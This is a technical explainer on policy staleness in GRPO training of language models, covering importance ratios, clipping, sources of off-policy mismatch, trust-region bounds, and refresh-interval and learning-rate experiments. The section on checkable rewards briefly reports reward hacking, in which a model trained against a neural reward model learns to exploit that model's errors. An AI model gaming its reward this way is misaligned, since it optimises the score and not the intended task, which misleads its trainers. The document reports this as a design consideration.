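# Policy staleness in group-relative policy optimisation: how large and repeated updates destabilise reward and entropy

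## How GRPO works and where its two policies part

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for large language models, used mostly to improve their reasoning in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the training software raises the probability of the better answers and lowers that of the worse ones. A training run repeats this cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

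In nearly every practical system, the copy of the model that generates the answers is slightly older than the copy being trained on them. The older copy is the *sampling policy*, the newer one is the *current policy*, and the number of optimiser updates between them is the *policy staleness* of the data. Using stale data saves a great deal of computing time but biases training. If the data is too stale or the update steps are too large, the reward can collapse or the model can end up generating almost the same answer every time.

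### Rewards that a program can check

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule for choosing the next action. A language model's policy is the set of next-token probabilities that its weights produce, and training changes the weights so that the policy earns more reward.

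For open-ended conversation, the reward usually comes from a second neural network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Mathematics and programming allow simpler rewards, such as those the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For a mathematics problem, the model must put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the code against test cases. A format reward of equal weight checks that the reasoning is between the required tags. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because large-scale training tends to teach the model to exploit the reward model's errors, a failure called reward hacking.

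This scheme does not grade the reasoning itself. It was used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the variant that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, still rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Results like this made GRPO with checkable rewards a standard method.

### From a group of answers to an update

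GRPO is derived from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Ordinary policy-gradient methods take one optimiser step on each batch of experience and then discard it. Schulman and colleagues wanted to take several steps, but found that repeated steps on the plain objective often changed the policy destructively. To address this, they introduced the clipping rule that GRPO also uses.

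PPO also needs a value model, a network that predicts how much reward to expect from a given point onwards, so that the algorithm can tell a good outcome from a merely expected one. With language models this network is typically about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train, because only the last token of an answer usually receives a score while the value model has to be accurate at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, dropped the value model and used the average score of the group as the expectation instead. One cycle then runs as follows:

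1. Freeze a copy of the current weights. This copy is the sampling policy.
2. For each question in the batch, sample a group of G answers from it.
3. Score every answer.
4. Turn the scores into advantages by comparing each answer with its own group.
5. Take one or more optimiser steps on the batch, then return to step 1.

The *advantage* of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

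Suppose a group has four answers and only one is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when correct answers are rarer. If only one answer in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about 3.87, and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. If all the answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) remove such groups from the batch in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*.

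GRPO in this form gives every token in an answer the whole answer's advantage. The decisive step of a proof therefore receives the same advantage as a digression, and GRPO relies on many samples to average out the difference. Not every system divides by the standard deviation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes advantages that only subtract the group mean, which would give 0.75 and −0.25 in the example above.

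### The importance ratio and the clip

Once the first optimiser step has changed the weights, the answers in the batch no longer come from the policy that is learning from them. GRPO corrects for this token by token with the *importance ratio*:

ρ = (token's probability under the current policy) / (its probability under the sampling policy)

Both probabilities are conditional on the same preceding text. A token that had probability 0.30 under the sampling policy and has probability 0.36 under the current policy has a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the token's contribution by 1.2 compensates for the sampling policy drawing it less often than the current policy would. The correction is partial because it ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed.

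The quantity that GRPO maximises is the average, over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces a ratio outside the interval by the nearer endpoint. Schulman and colleagues suggested ε = 0.2, an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The original formula also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. That reference is a third policy with no part in staleness, and many recent recipes, including that of He and colleagues, leave the penalty out.

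Without the clip, a token's gradient is A × ρ × the gradient of its log-probability. The clip matters only where the minimum picks the clipped term. That term is constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero. Working through the signs gives six cases:

| Advantage | Importance ratio | Term that the minimum picks | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | above 1 + ε | clipped, (1 + ε)A | **none** |
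| Positive | between the limits | ρA | kept |
| Positive | below 1 − ε | ρA | kept |
| Negative | above 1 + ε | ρA | kept |
| Negative | between the limits | ρA | kept |
| Negative | below 1 − ε | clipped, (1 − ε)A | **none** |

A token loses its gradient only when its probability has already moved past the clipping limit in the direction the update would push it. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the gradient remains and can bring it back. Clipping does not itself move the ratio back within the limit, and because all tokens share the same weights, gradients from the rest of the batch can push a clipped token's ratio well past it.

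Clipping made a large difference in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks with three random seeds each, scaling the scores so that a random policy had 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the objective with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, a negative score caused by one task, the half-cheetah. The policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results show that repeated unrestrained steps are hazardous but not which ε is right for a language model.

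Language-model developers have chosen very different values of ε. *DeepSeek-R1* reports ε = 10 for its first reinforcement-learning stage, which gives an interval from −9 to 11. A ratio of probabilities is never negative, so only the upper limit can take effect, and clipping never removes the gradient of tokens with negative advantage. The paper describes the choice as a trade-off, because a low value removes the gradient of a significant number of tokens and degrades performance, while a high value may make training unstable.

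A token's ratio is the exponential of the total change in its log-probability. If each update raises the log-probability of a token in the earlier group's one correct answer by 0.05, the ratio is e^0.15, or 1.16, after three updates and e^0.20, or 1.22, after four. This is above the upper limit of 1.2, so the token contributes nothing to the fifth update. If the learning rate is doubled and the model responds in proportion, each update adds 0.10 and the ratio reaches 1.22 after two. At the original rate, a token in one of the wrong answers whose log-probability falls by 0.05 per update passes the lower limit of 0.8 after five.

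So the number of updates does not by itself determine how far apart the policies are. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the gap between the current weights and the sampling weights as the sum, over every update since the last copy, of the learning rate times the direction the optimiser chose. Four updates at one learning rate move the weights as far as two at double the rate if they all point the same way. Updates in different directions partly cancel, which the steady rise in the example leaves out.

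### Four sources of mismatch

The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* allows any number of optimiser steps on each batch, but the reported run took only one before sampling again. At that step the two policies have identical weights, so every ratio is 1, apart from rounding, and the clip has no effect. Later practice moved away from this. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) observe in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* that standard GRPO implementations almost never train strictly on-policy, that is, on answers from exactly the current policy. The resulting difference in token probabilities, the *off-policy mismatch*, has four sources.

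Engineers often sample a large batch of answers and divide it into mini-batches, taking one optimiser step on each. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them at random into 16 mini-batches of 512. The model learned from each answer only once, but the answers in the last mini-batch were 15 updates old by the time it reached them. Tian and colleagues give about four updates per batch as the typical setting.

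**Passing over the batch again.** The same answers can also serve several times. He and colleagues combine this with splitting in one formula for the number of *inner updates*, the optimiser steps on one batch:

inner updates = (batch size / mini-batch size) × number of passes

One pass over a batch of 64 prompts in mini-batches of 16 gives four inner updates, as do four passes over the undivided batch. Staleness runs from zero to three in both cases, but splitting the batch makes each gradient noisier because it averages over fewer answers, whereas repeated passes use the full batch for each gradient but train on the same tokens four times.

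Asynchronous systems let some processors generate answers while others train. The sampler uses a copy of the weights that it replaces only occasionally, and the number of optimiser updates between replacements is the *refresh interval*, S. In Song and colleagues' simplified schedule, staleness rises from 0 to S − 1 updates and returns to 0 at each refresh, so it averages (S − 1)/2, or 7.5 updates when S = 16.

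Real pipelines add delays to this sawtooth. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the lag from infrequent refreshing from the lag that remains even with a refresh after every step. Some lag remains because the software must export, convert and load the new weights, the sampler must write the answer, and the finished answer may wait in a queue. This delay can stay roughly constant while a system runs steadily, but it varies with queue length and the time each stage takes.

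Different versions of the policy may even generate parts of the same answer. DeepSeek's system interrupts generation for training as soon as enough answers are complete, then resumes the unfinished ones with the new weights. The first tokens of a long answer can therefore come from a policy several updates older than the one that generated the last tokens. In that case, "the sampling policy" for each token means the version that generated it.

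**Numerical differences.** Generation and training usually run on separate software, each with its own arithmetic shortcuts, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when the weights are identical. This *training-inference mismatch* exists before the first update.

The arithmetic allows a clean separation of this last source from the other three. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compute one additional number for each token: its log-probability at the sampler's weights but in the training software. The total gap in log-probability then splits exactly in two:

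log p(current weights, training software) − log p(sampler's weights, generation software)
= [log p(current weights, training software) − log p(sampler's weights, training software)]
+ [log p(sampler's weights, training software) − log p(sampler's weights, generation software)]

The first bracket is the effect of staleness, and the second is the effect of using different software for generation and training. Suppose the generation software assigns a token a log-probability of −1.20 when sampling it. The training software computes −1.18 at the same weights and −1.03 after some updates. Staleness then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.17 gap, and software for 0.02. In Li and colleagues' experiments on two small models, the software part stayed roughly constant during training while the staleness part grew with the updates. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that even if the software agreed perfectly,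 sequential mini-batches and asynchronous sampling would still create staleness.

The ratio's denominator determines which of these sources the clip can limit. Li and colleagues describe two conventions, in which the training software computes the denominator with either the sampler's weights or the weights it held just before the current batch. Under the second convention, every ratio starts at 1 when a batch arrives, however old its answers are, so the clip limits only the inner updates and not the drift that built up while the answers sat in a queue.

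### Why engineers accept old answers

Fresh data would remove three of the four sources, but generating it is slow. A model must write an answer one token at a time, although it can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel during training. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that generation took 50% to 76% of the time in each training step, with a larger share for longer answers. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports 64% to 82% for synchronous training, in which every update waits for the whole batch.

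The waiting is worse than one would expect from the averages, because a few answers run far longer than the rest. In one of Gholipour and colleagues' workloads, which was deliberately given a long tail, the median request took 5 seconds, but one step had to wait 94 seconds for its longest request. The pattern is general, and across all the workloads, idle time made up 17% to 57% of the generation phase as processors that had finished their share waited for the rest. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that reasoning models make this bottleneck much worse, since a hard problem can need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer.

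More processors shorten the training computation, but *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025), on a system for asynchronous training, notes that they only marginally reduce the wait for the longest answers. A step cannot end before its longest answer does, and Gholipour and colleagues found that the median step finished within 1.4% of that bound. Even a scheduler that knew the length of every answer in advance and spread the work accordingly changed the finishing time by no more than 0.2%.

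Refreshing the generation policy also takes time and memory. Each switch between generation and training requires copying weights from one system to the other. To switch quickly, many systems keep the data structures for training in memory while they generate, which leaves less room for generation. Tian and colleagues count 1,024 such switches in a run of 4,096 updates with four updates per batch.

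Training on older answers avoids much of this waiting, and large developers now do it routinely. DeepSeek uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement-learning tasks. It limits how much old data may enter training and masks tokens that are too stale. Asynchronous generation also causes a problem unrelated to staleness. Short answers finish first and are overrepresented in the early batches, so DeepSeek's system can discard some of them.

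Asynchrony lets the trainer work without waiting for generation, but it doesn't fix the imbalance among the generating processors. Gholipour and colleagues found that the idle share of these processors rose from 17% with no permitted staleness to 22% with one step and 27% with two, because the system admitted more requests at once and these queued behind the long ones.

Many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges best and keeps the reward stable, according to *Seer* (2025). They can reduce its delays in other ways, such as decoding the last few answers faster or, as Gholipour and colleagues propose, stopping the longest answer once enough of its group has finished. *DeepSeekMath* offers an early hint of the value of fresh data. It compares two runs that fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers. One run took its answers from the original model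 throughout, and the other took them from the model as it learned. The two did about equally well early on, when the policies still resembled each other, but the run with fresh answers pulled clearly ahead later. This supports the view that staleness hurts training, but it doesn't show how much staleness a GRPO run can tolerate, because the first run never refreshed its data at all and the method was simpler than GRPO.

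### Reward and entropy as gauges

Researchers follow two quantities to judge whether a run is healthy. One is the mean reward on the training answers. Song and colleagues define collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in it. The other is *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For a single position it is

H = −Σ p ln p

summed over the vocabulary, and a run's reported entropy is the average over the positions in its answers. If four tokens are equally likely at 0.25 each, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. With probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 it is about 0.94. With 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of the others it is about 0.17, and the model will write the same token nearly every time.

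Some fall in entropy is natural, since a model that has learned the right step should give it a high probability. *Entropy collapse* is a rapid fall to a very low level. According to He et al., the answers then lose their diversity and the model's behaviour becomes harder to change through further training. GRPO is particularly vulnerable because it learns only from differences in score within a group of answers. If a model solves a problem half the time, all four answers in a group of four will get the same score in one case out of eight. If it has settled into solving or failing that problem 95% of the time, the four scores match in about 81% of groups, and the answers in those groups have zero advantage.

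Staleness also makes the logged reward lag behind the current policy. The sampling policy generates the training answers, so their mean reward measures the performance of that older copy, not of the weights the optimiser is changing. With a refresh interval of 64, the current policy can deteriorate for dozens of updates while the logged reward holds steady, and the drop appears only when the sampler loads the new weights. Song and colleagues therefore date a collapse by the first refreshed copy whose answers show the drop.

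## Why answers from an older policy mislead the update

Stale answers also bias the update. GRPO raises a *surrogate objective*, a stand-in for the average reward that the training software can compute from the sampling policy's answers. When the policy being trained is close to the sampling policy, a small step that raises the surrogate also raises the average reward. When it is further away, an update can raise the surrogate while lowering the average reward.

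### The probability of a whole answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For an answer of T tokens,

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × … × p(token T | all earlier tokens)

with every factor also conditional on the question. The aim of training is to raise J, the average reward of the answers that the current policy would write. The batch contains answers from the sampling policy instead. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another, offers an exact correction. It multiplies each answer's reward by the *whole-answer ratio*

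w = (answer's probability under the current policy) / (its probability under the sampling policy) = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

where ρₜ is the importance ratio of token t. The average of w × reward over the sampling policy's answers is then exactly J, as long as the sampling policy could have written anything that the current policy can.

The whole-answer ratio w can be very large or very small even when every token's ratio is close to 1. Suppose every token in a 4,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.001, well within the usual clipping interval of 0.8 to 1.2. Then w is 1.001^4000, or about 55. If every token's ratio is 0.999 instead, w is about 0.018. The first answer would count about 3,000 times as much as the second, although no token's probability has changed by more than 0.1%.

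Real ratios fall on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but long answers still produce extreme products. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive that if token ratios are independent, the standard deviation of the logarithm of their product grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A standard deviation of 0.01 per token becomes 0.63 after 4,000 tokens, a factor of about 1.9, while 0.05 per token becomes 3.2, a factor of about 24.

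The variance of w grows exponentially with the number of tokens T, as (1 + v)^T − 1, where v is the variance of a single token's ratio. With v = 0.001 and 4,000 tokens, it is about 54. Since w must average 1, so large a variance means that most answers count for very little and a few dominate the batch. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off, in which weighting by the whole answer has no bias but has a variance exponential in the answer's length.

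### What token ratios leave out

GRPO uses a cheaper correction and weights each token by its own ratio. Without the clip, and with the plain reward in place of the advantage, its surrogate is

L = average of R × [(ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + … + (ρ_T − 1)]

over the sampling policy's answers, where R is the answer's reward. L estimates how much better the current policy is than the sampling policy. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) describes the single-token ratio as a practical replacement for the full product, with a gap that grows as the policies diverge. A token's own ratio omits how likely the current policy is to reach the *prefix*, the text before that token. It also omits how the current policy would continue afterwards.

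A two-token example shows how answers from an older policy can mislead the update. Suppose the first token chooses a method, algebra or induction, and the second gives the result. The sampling policy chooses each method half the time and succeeds in 20% of its algebra answers and 40% of its induction answers, so its average reward is 0.30. After some updates, the current policy succeeds 70% of the time with algebra and still 40% of the time with induction. It also chooses induction more often, 70% of the time, because induction scored better in the batch. Its true average reward is now 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.49.

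The current policy would now do best to switch to algebra. But in the batch, algebra still succeeds 20% of the time and induction 40%, and the first token's ratio corrects only for how often each method comes up. Another update on the same answers therefore pushes the policy further towards induction. If it reaches 90% induction, the true reward falls from 0.49 to 0.43, while the surrogate L rises from 0.29 to 0.33.

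The whole-answer ratio would have prevented this. A correct result after algebra has a second-token ratio of 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, so algebra's success rate in the reweighted batch is 0.2 × 3.5, or 70%, which matches the current policy. The example also has prefixes in the wrong proportion, because half of the batch's second tokens follow algebra, although the current policy chooses algebra only 30% of the time. Mistakes in algebra therefore have more influence on the update than they should.

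The changes in this example are much larger than the usual clipping interval allows. In a long answer, though, thousands of small changes can add up to the same kind of error even when each one stays inside the interval.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) shows that the weight a token should have is the product of all importance ratios up to and including that token. Zhang and colleagues prove the same and add that the ratios of later tokens average 1 whatever the prefix was, so including them adds variance without reducing bias.

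Both proofs assume an advantage that measures how good the token is if the *current* policy writes the rest of the answer. GRPO has only the final score of an answer that the sampling policy finished. In the example, the first token's prefix product is its own ratio, so correcting with prefix products would still push the policy towards induction. Using prefix products with GRPO's advantages therefore fixes only one of the two omissions.

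### Why the surrogate works for small steps

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, give a short account of why token weighting works at all. The authors belong to the team at Alibaba that develops the Qwen models. They write each ratio as 1 + δₜ, where δₜ is small, and multiply out the whole-answer ratio:

w = (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) = 1 + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T) + products of two or more δs

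If the δs are small enough, their products are negligible and w is close to 1 plus their sum. Multiplying that sum by the reward and averaging gives L, so the surrogate is a first-order approximation. Its gradient equals that of J at the sampling policy, but the two gradients differ more as the products grow.

How small the δs must be depends on the length of the answer. For 4,000 tokens that all have the same ratio:

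| Ratio of every token | 1 + sum of the δs | Exact whole-answer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00001 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 1.0001 | 1.40 | 1.49 |
| 1.001 | 5.0 | 54.5 |

The approximation fails so quickly because 4,000 tokens form almost 8 million pairs, and each pair adds δ² to the ratio. Together the pairs add only 0.08 when δ = 0.0001, but they add 8 when δ = 0.001, and products of three or more δs then add even more.

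This is why large updates and repeated updates have the same effect. If doubling the learning rate or the number of updates moves the policy twice as far in one direction, each δ roughly doubles. The sum of the δs, which the surrogate includes, also roughly doubles, while the products of pairs of δs, which it omits, roughly quadruple.

The first-order match holds only for versions of GRPO that sum over the tokens of an answer. The original formula averages over them, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts four times as much as one in a 4,000-token answer. Zheng and colleagues point out that this breaks the match even when the two policies are identical. Fresh data therefore cannot remove the bias. In their runs, training with this bias stayed stable but reached lower final performance, so a biased surrogate does not always lead to collapse.

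### An exact account of the error

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *performance-difference identity*, an exact formula for how much better one policy is than another. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for language models, which have answers of limited length and one reward at the end:

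J(current policy) − J(sampling policy) = L − Δ

L is the surrogate above, and the error term is

Δ = average of R × Σₜ (ρₜ − 1)(1 − ρₜ₊₁ × ρₜ₊₂ × … × ρ_T)

again over the sampling policy's answers. The derivation changes one token's probability at a time from the sampling policy's value to the current policy's. For two tokens it comes down to

ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)ρ₂

The surrogate L replaces the final ρ₂ with 1, and Δ is the resulting difference between L and the true gain. In the example with algebra and induction, L was 0.29 and Δ was 0.10, so the true gain was 0.19. After the further update, L rose to 0.33 but Δ doubled to 0.20, so the true gain fell to 0.13.

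Nobody can compute Δ reliably for long answers, because it contains the same unstable products as w. But theorists can bound its size, given how far apart the two policies are. This requires a measure of distance between two next-token distributions p and q.

**Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p − q|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other, and it lies between 0 and 1. If the sampling policy gives four tokens the probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and the current policy gives them 0.73, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.09, the absolute differences add up to 0.06 and the distance is half that, 0.03.

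**Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence** averages the difference in log-probability:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

The KL divergence in the same example is about 0.0022. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, it has no upper limit, and it generally changes if p and q swap places. By Pinsker's inequality, the square of the total variation distance is never more than half the KL divergence. Here, 0.03² is 0.0009 and half the divergence is 0.0011. KL divergence is convenient for long answers because the divergence between two policies' distributions over whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each position.

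### A lower bound on the improvement

Let D be the largest total variation distance between the two policies after any possible prefix, and ξ the largest absolute reward. Qi and colleagues prove that

J(current policy) − J(sampling policy) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

The proof bounds the two factors in Δ separately. The average of |ρₜ − 1| is twice the total variation distance at that position, so it is at most 2D. The average of |1 − ρₜ₊₁…ρ_T| is twice the distance between the two policies' distributions over the whole rest of the answer. That distance grows by at most D per token, so this average is at most 2(T − t)D. Multiplying the two bounds together and by ξ, then summing over all positions, gives the penalty.

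If the surrogate L exceeds the penalty, the current policy is guaranteed to be better than the sampling policy. For T = 4,000 and ξ = 1, the penalty is 0.32 at D = 0.0001, so a predicted gain above 0.32 would be enough. At D = 0.001 the penalty is about 32, while L can be at most 2ξTD, which is 8. The bound is then uninformative, because rewards between 0 and 1 already limit the difference between two policies to 1. The maximum of L exceeds the penalty only when D is below 1/(T − 1), or 0.00025 for this length, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement at any larger D.

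Length matters as much as distance because the penalty grows with the square of each. At D = 0.001, the penalty is 0.02 for 100 tokens and 0.5 for 500. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same point with KL divergence in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*. For 4,096 tokens and a largest divergence of 0.0001 per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677 when the highest possible reward is 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to between 4 and 8, depending on what else is known about the two policies, but that is still too large for a reward of at most 1.

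D is also a worst case over every prefix the model could reach, including some that no batch will contain. Qi and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that uses averages. Its penalty is 4ξ times the sum of the average distances at each position. This penalty grows more slowly with length, but L is at most 2ξ times the same sum. The second bound therefore limits how much worse the current policy might be, but it can never guarantee an improvement.

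### From trust regions to clipping

The practice of keeping the new policy close to the old one comes from the same kind of bound. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked on simulated robots that swim, hop and walk, and on Atari games. They noted that the first-order match guarantees improvement for a sufficiently small step but gives no guidance on how small. Kakade and Langford had found a bound that answered this for one special kind of update, in which the new policy is a mixture of the old policy and another. The 2015 paper extended it to any pair of policies, with the penalty

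4εγD² / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest absolute advantage and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter (100 when γ = 0.99), and it plays the role of T in the bound for language models. GRPO does not discount later tokens, so γ = 1 and the older penalty is infinite, which is why Qi and colleagues needed a new derivation.

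Under the bound, the surrogate minus the penalty never exceeds the true improvement, and both are zero when the policy has not changed. Any new policy that makes this difference positive must therefore be better than the old one. Repeatedly choosing such a policy would give a sequence of policies that never get worse.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues did not use this procedure because the penalty would have made the steps very small. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximises the surrogate while keeping the KL divergence from the old policy below a chosen limit. The policies that meet this condition form the *trust region*. The original guarantee requires a limit on the largest divergence over all states. Checking every state is impractical, so TRPO limits the average and loses that guarantee. It still tended to improve the policy steadily, and in the experiments the average limit worked about as well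 as the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later gave the average version a worst-case guarantee, which limits how much performance a step can lose.

TRPO needs an approximation to the curvature of the constraint at each update, which is expensive for large networks. PPO replaced the constraint with the clip in 2017. The connection between the two is a simple identity:

total variation distance = ½ × average of |ρ − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy

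Computing the distance at one position requires the ratios of all tokens in the vocabulary. The clip uses only the token that the sampling policy drew, and tests whether its |ρ − 1| is above the limit. Qi and colleagues describe this as a single-sample estimate of the distance.

A single sampled token can give a poor estimate of how far the policy has moved. Suppose the sampling policy has the probabilities 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 as before, and the current policy has 0.60, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10. The total variation distance is 0.1. If the first token is sampled, its ratio is 0.86 and it passes the test. If the second is sampled, its ratio is 2 and it fails, so it loses its gradient if its advantage is positive. The last two tokens have a ratio of 1 and pass. The same change in the policy therefore passes 90% of the time, depending only on which token is drawn.

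The clip also has a weaker justification than the penalty. Schulman and colleagues showed that the clipped objective never exceeds the unclipped surrogate and matches it to first order, so it is a cautious estimate of the surrogate. But it is not a lower bound on the reward, because the surrogate itself can overestimate the gain, as it did in the algebra and induction example.

### Why staleness and software mismatch both matter

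The first-order argument requires the current policy to be close to the policy that generated the answers, including any differences between the generation and training software. Zheng and colleagues express this by writing each token's ratio as a software factor times a staleness factor. These factors come from exponentiating the two parts of the log-probability gap described earlier. The gaps of 0.02 and 0.15 in that example become factors of 1.02 and 1.16, which multiply to give a ratio of about 1.19.

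The approximation holds only if the product stays close to 1 for nearly every token, so in practice both factors must stay close to 1. Identical software does not help if the answers are very old, and the software factor remains even when the answers are perfectly fresh. Over thousands of tokens, even a small numerical difference can add up. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that such differences can cause collapse on their own. The Qwen team's experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model also support the argument.

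Liu and colleagues use a slightly different criterion. They consider the bias of token-level weighting tolerable if it comes only from weight updates and something like the clip keeps it in check, but intolerable if the mismatch is large and has several sources. The bound does not settle this practical judgement, since D measures the total distance whatever its cause.

### What a failed guarantee means

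A penalty above 1 means only that the theory cannot rule out a loss. The proof assumes that the policies differ by D after every prefix and that all these differences affect the reward in the worst possible way. In a real run, most next-token distributions barely change, and many of the changes cancel or have no effect on whether the answer is correct.

Successful runs are far outside the range that the bound covers. Qi and colleagues trained models stably with a mask that acts only once the estimated total variation distance at a token exceeds 0.15 or 0.2. If D equalled those thresholds, the penalty for a 4,000-token answer would be about 720,000 or 1.3 million. Even a distance of 0.1, which corresponds to an average |ρ − 1| of 0.2, gives a penalty of about 320,000 at that length. Some of their runs allowed answers of more than 16,000 tokens, for which the penalty would be larger still.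 The bound is therefore no use for choosing a clipping limit or a refresh interval.

The theory also leaves out much of what happens in training. It compares two policies at one moment, whereas a collapse may develop over hundreds of updates. It assumes L is known exactly, although GRPO estimates it from a limited number of answers. The theory also doesn't include entropy, so a policy could improve at every step and still lose the variety that later training needs.

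The theory predicts that more drift and longer answers should make the surrogate less reliable. An experiment by Lei and colleagues partly fits this prediction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model either on fresh answers or on answers delayed by two rounds of sampling and training. With the delay, GRPO's reward was much lower and fluctuated widely, and its entropy became unstable. But a related method, CISPO, which limits the size of a token's weight without removing its gradient, collapsed both with and without the delay, so staleness cannot have been the only cause of that collapse.

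## Varying the refresh interval and the learning rate together

The theory gives no usable limit on staleness, so developers have to find one by experiment. Song and colleagues did this for plain GRPO by varying the refresh interval S and the learning rate η together. They report that runs stayed stable when S × η was small enough, and that the runs that collapsed did so at about the same *cumulative learning rate*, which is the number of updates multiplied by η.

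### The sweep

The main experiments used Meta's small models Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Every update used a new batch of 256 problems with eight answers each, so no answer was used twice. With S = 32, the same copy of the weights generated 65,536 answers, and by the time the policy learned from the last batch, it was 31 updates ahead of that copy.

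The clipping limit was the usual 0.2, and the learning rate stayed constant. Only the clip and a small penalty for moving away from the starting model restrained the effects of staleness.

The table gives the first refreshed copy whose answers showed a collapse in reward. The counts were the same for both models.

| Refresh interval | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
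| S = 8 | 4th | 8th | stable | stable |
| S = 16 | 2nd | 4th | 10th | stable |
| S = 32 | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
| **Updates at collapse** | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

With S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the model took 32 updates on answers from the untrained copy and had collapsed by the first refresh. "Stable" means that a run had not collapsed when the researchers stopped it, which they did once it had clearly outlasted the failing runs at the same learning rate.

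### A boundary in the product S × η

In the three stable runs for each model, the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was 0.8 × 10⁻⁶ or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. Every run with a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. A longer refresh interval therefore needs a lower learning rate, roughly in inverse proportion. This is consistent with how the distance between the two policies depends on both the number and the size of the updates.

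Song and colleagues located the boundary more precisely with longer runs of the 3B model at S = 32. Learning rates of 5, 6, 7 and 8 × 10⁻⁸ all stayed stable for roughly 1,400 updates. The highest of these multiplied by S is 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, so the boundary for this model and refresh interval lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

The evidence for exact inverse proportion is weaker. At S = 8, the highest stable learning rate is between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, and at S = 32 it is between 8 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Quadrupling the refresh interval therefore lowered the limit by a factor of 2 to 6.25. Inverse proportion predicts a factor of 4, which is within this range, but a noticeably weaker or stronger dependence would also fit. The average staleness, (S − 1)/2, separates the stable runs from the failing ones just as well as S does.

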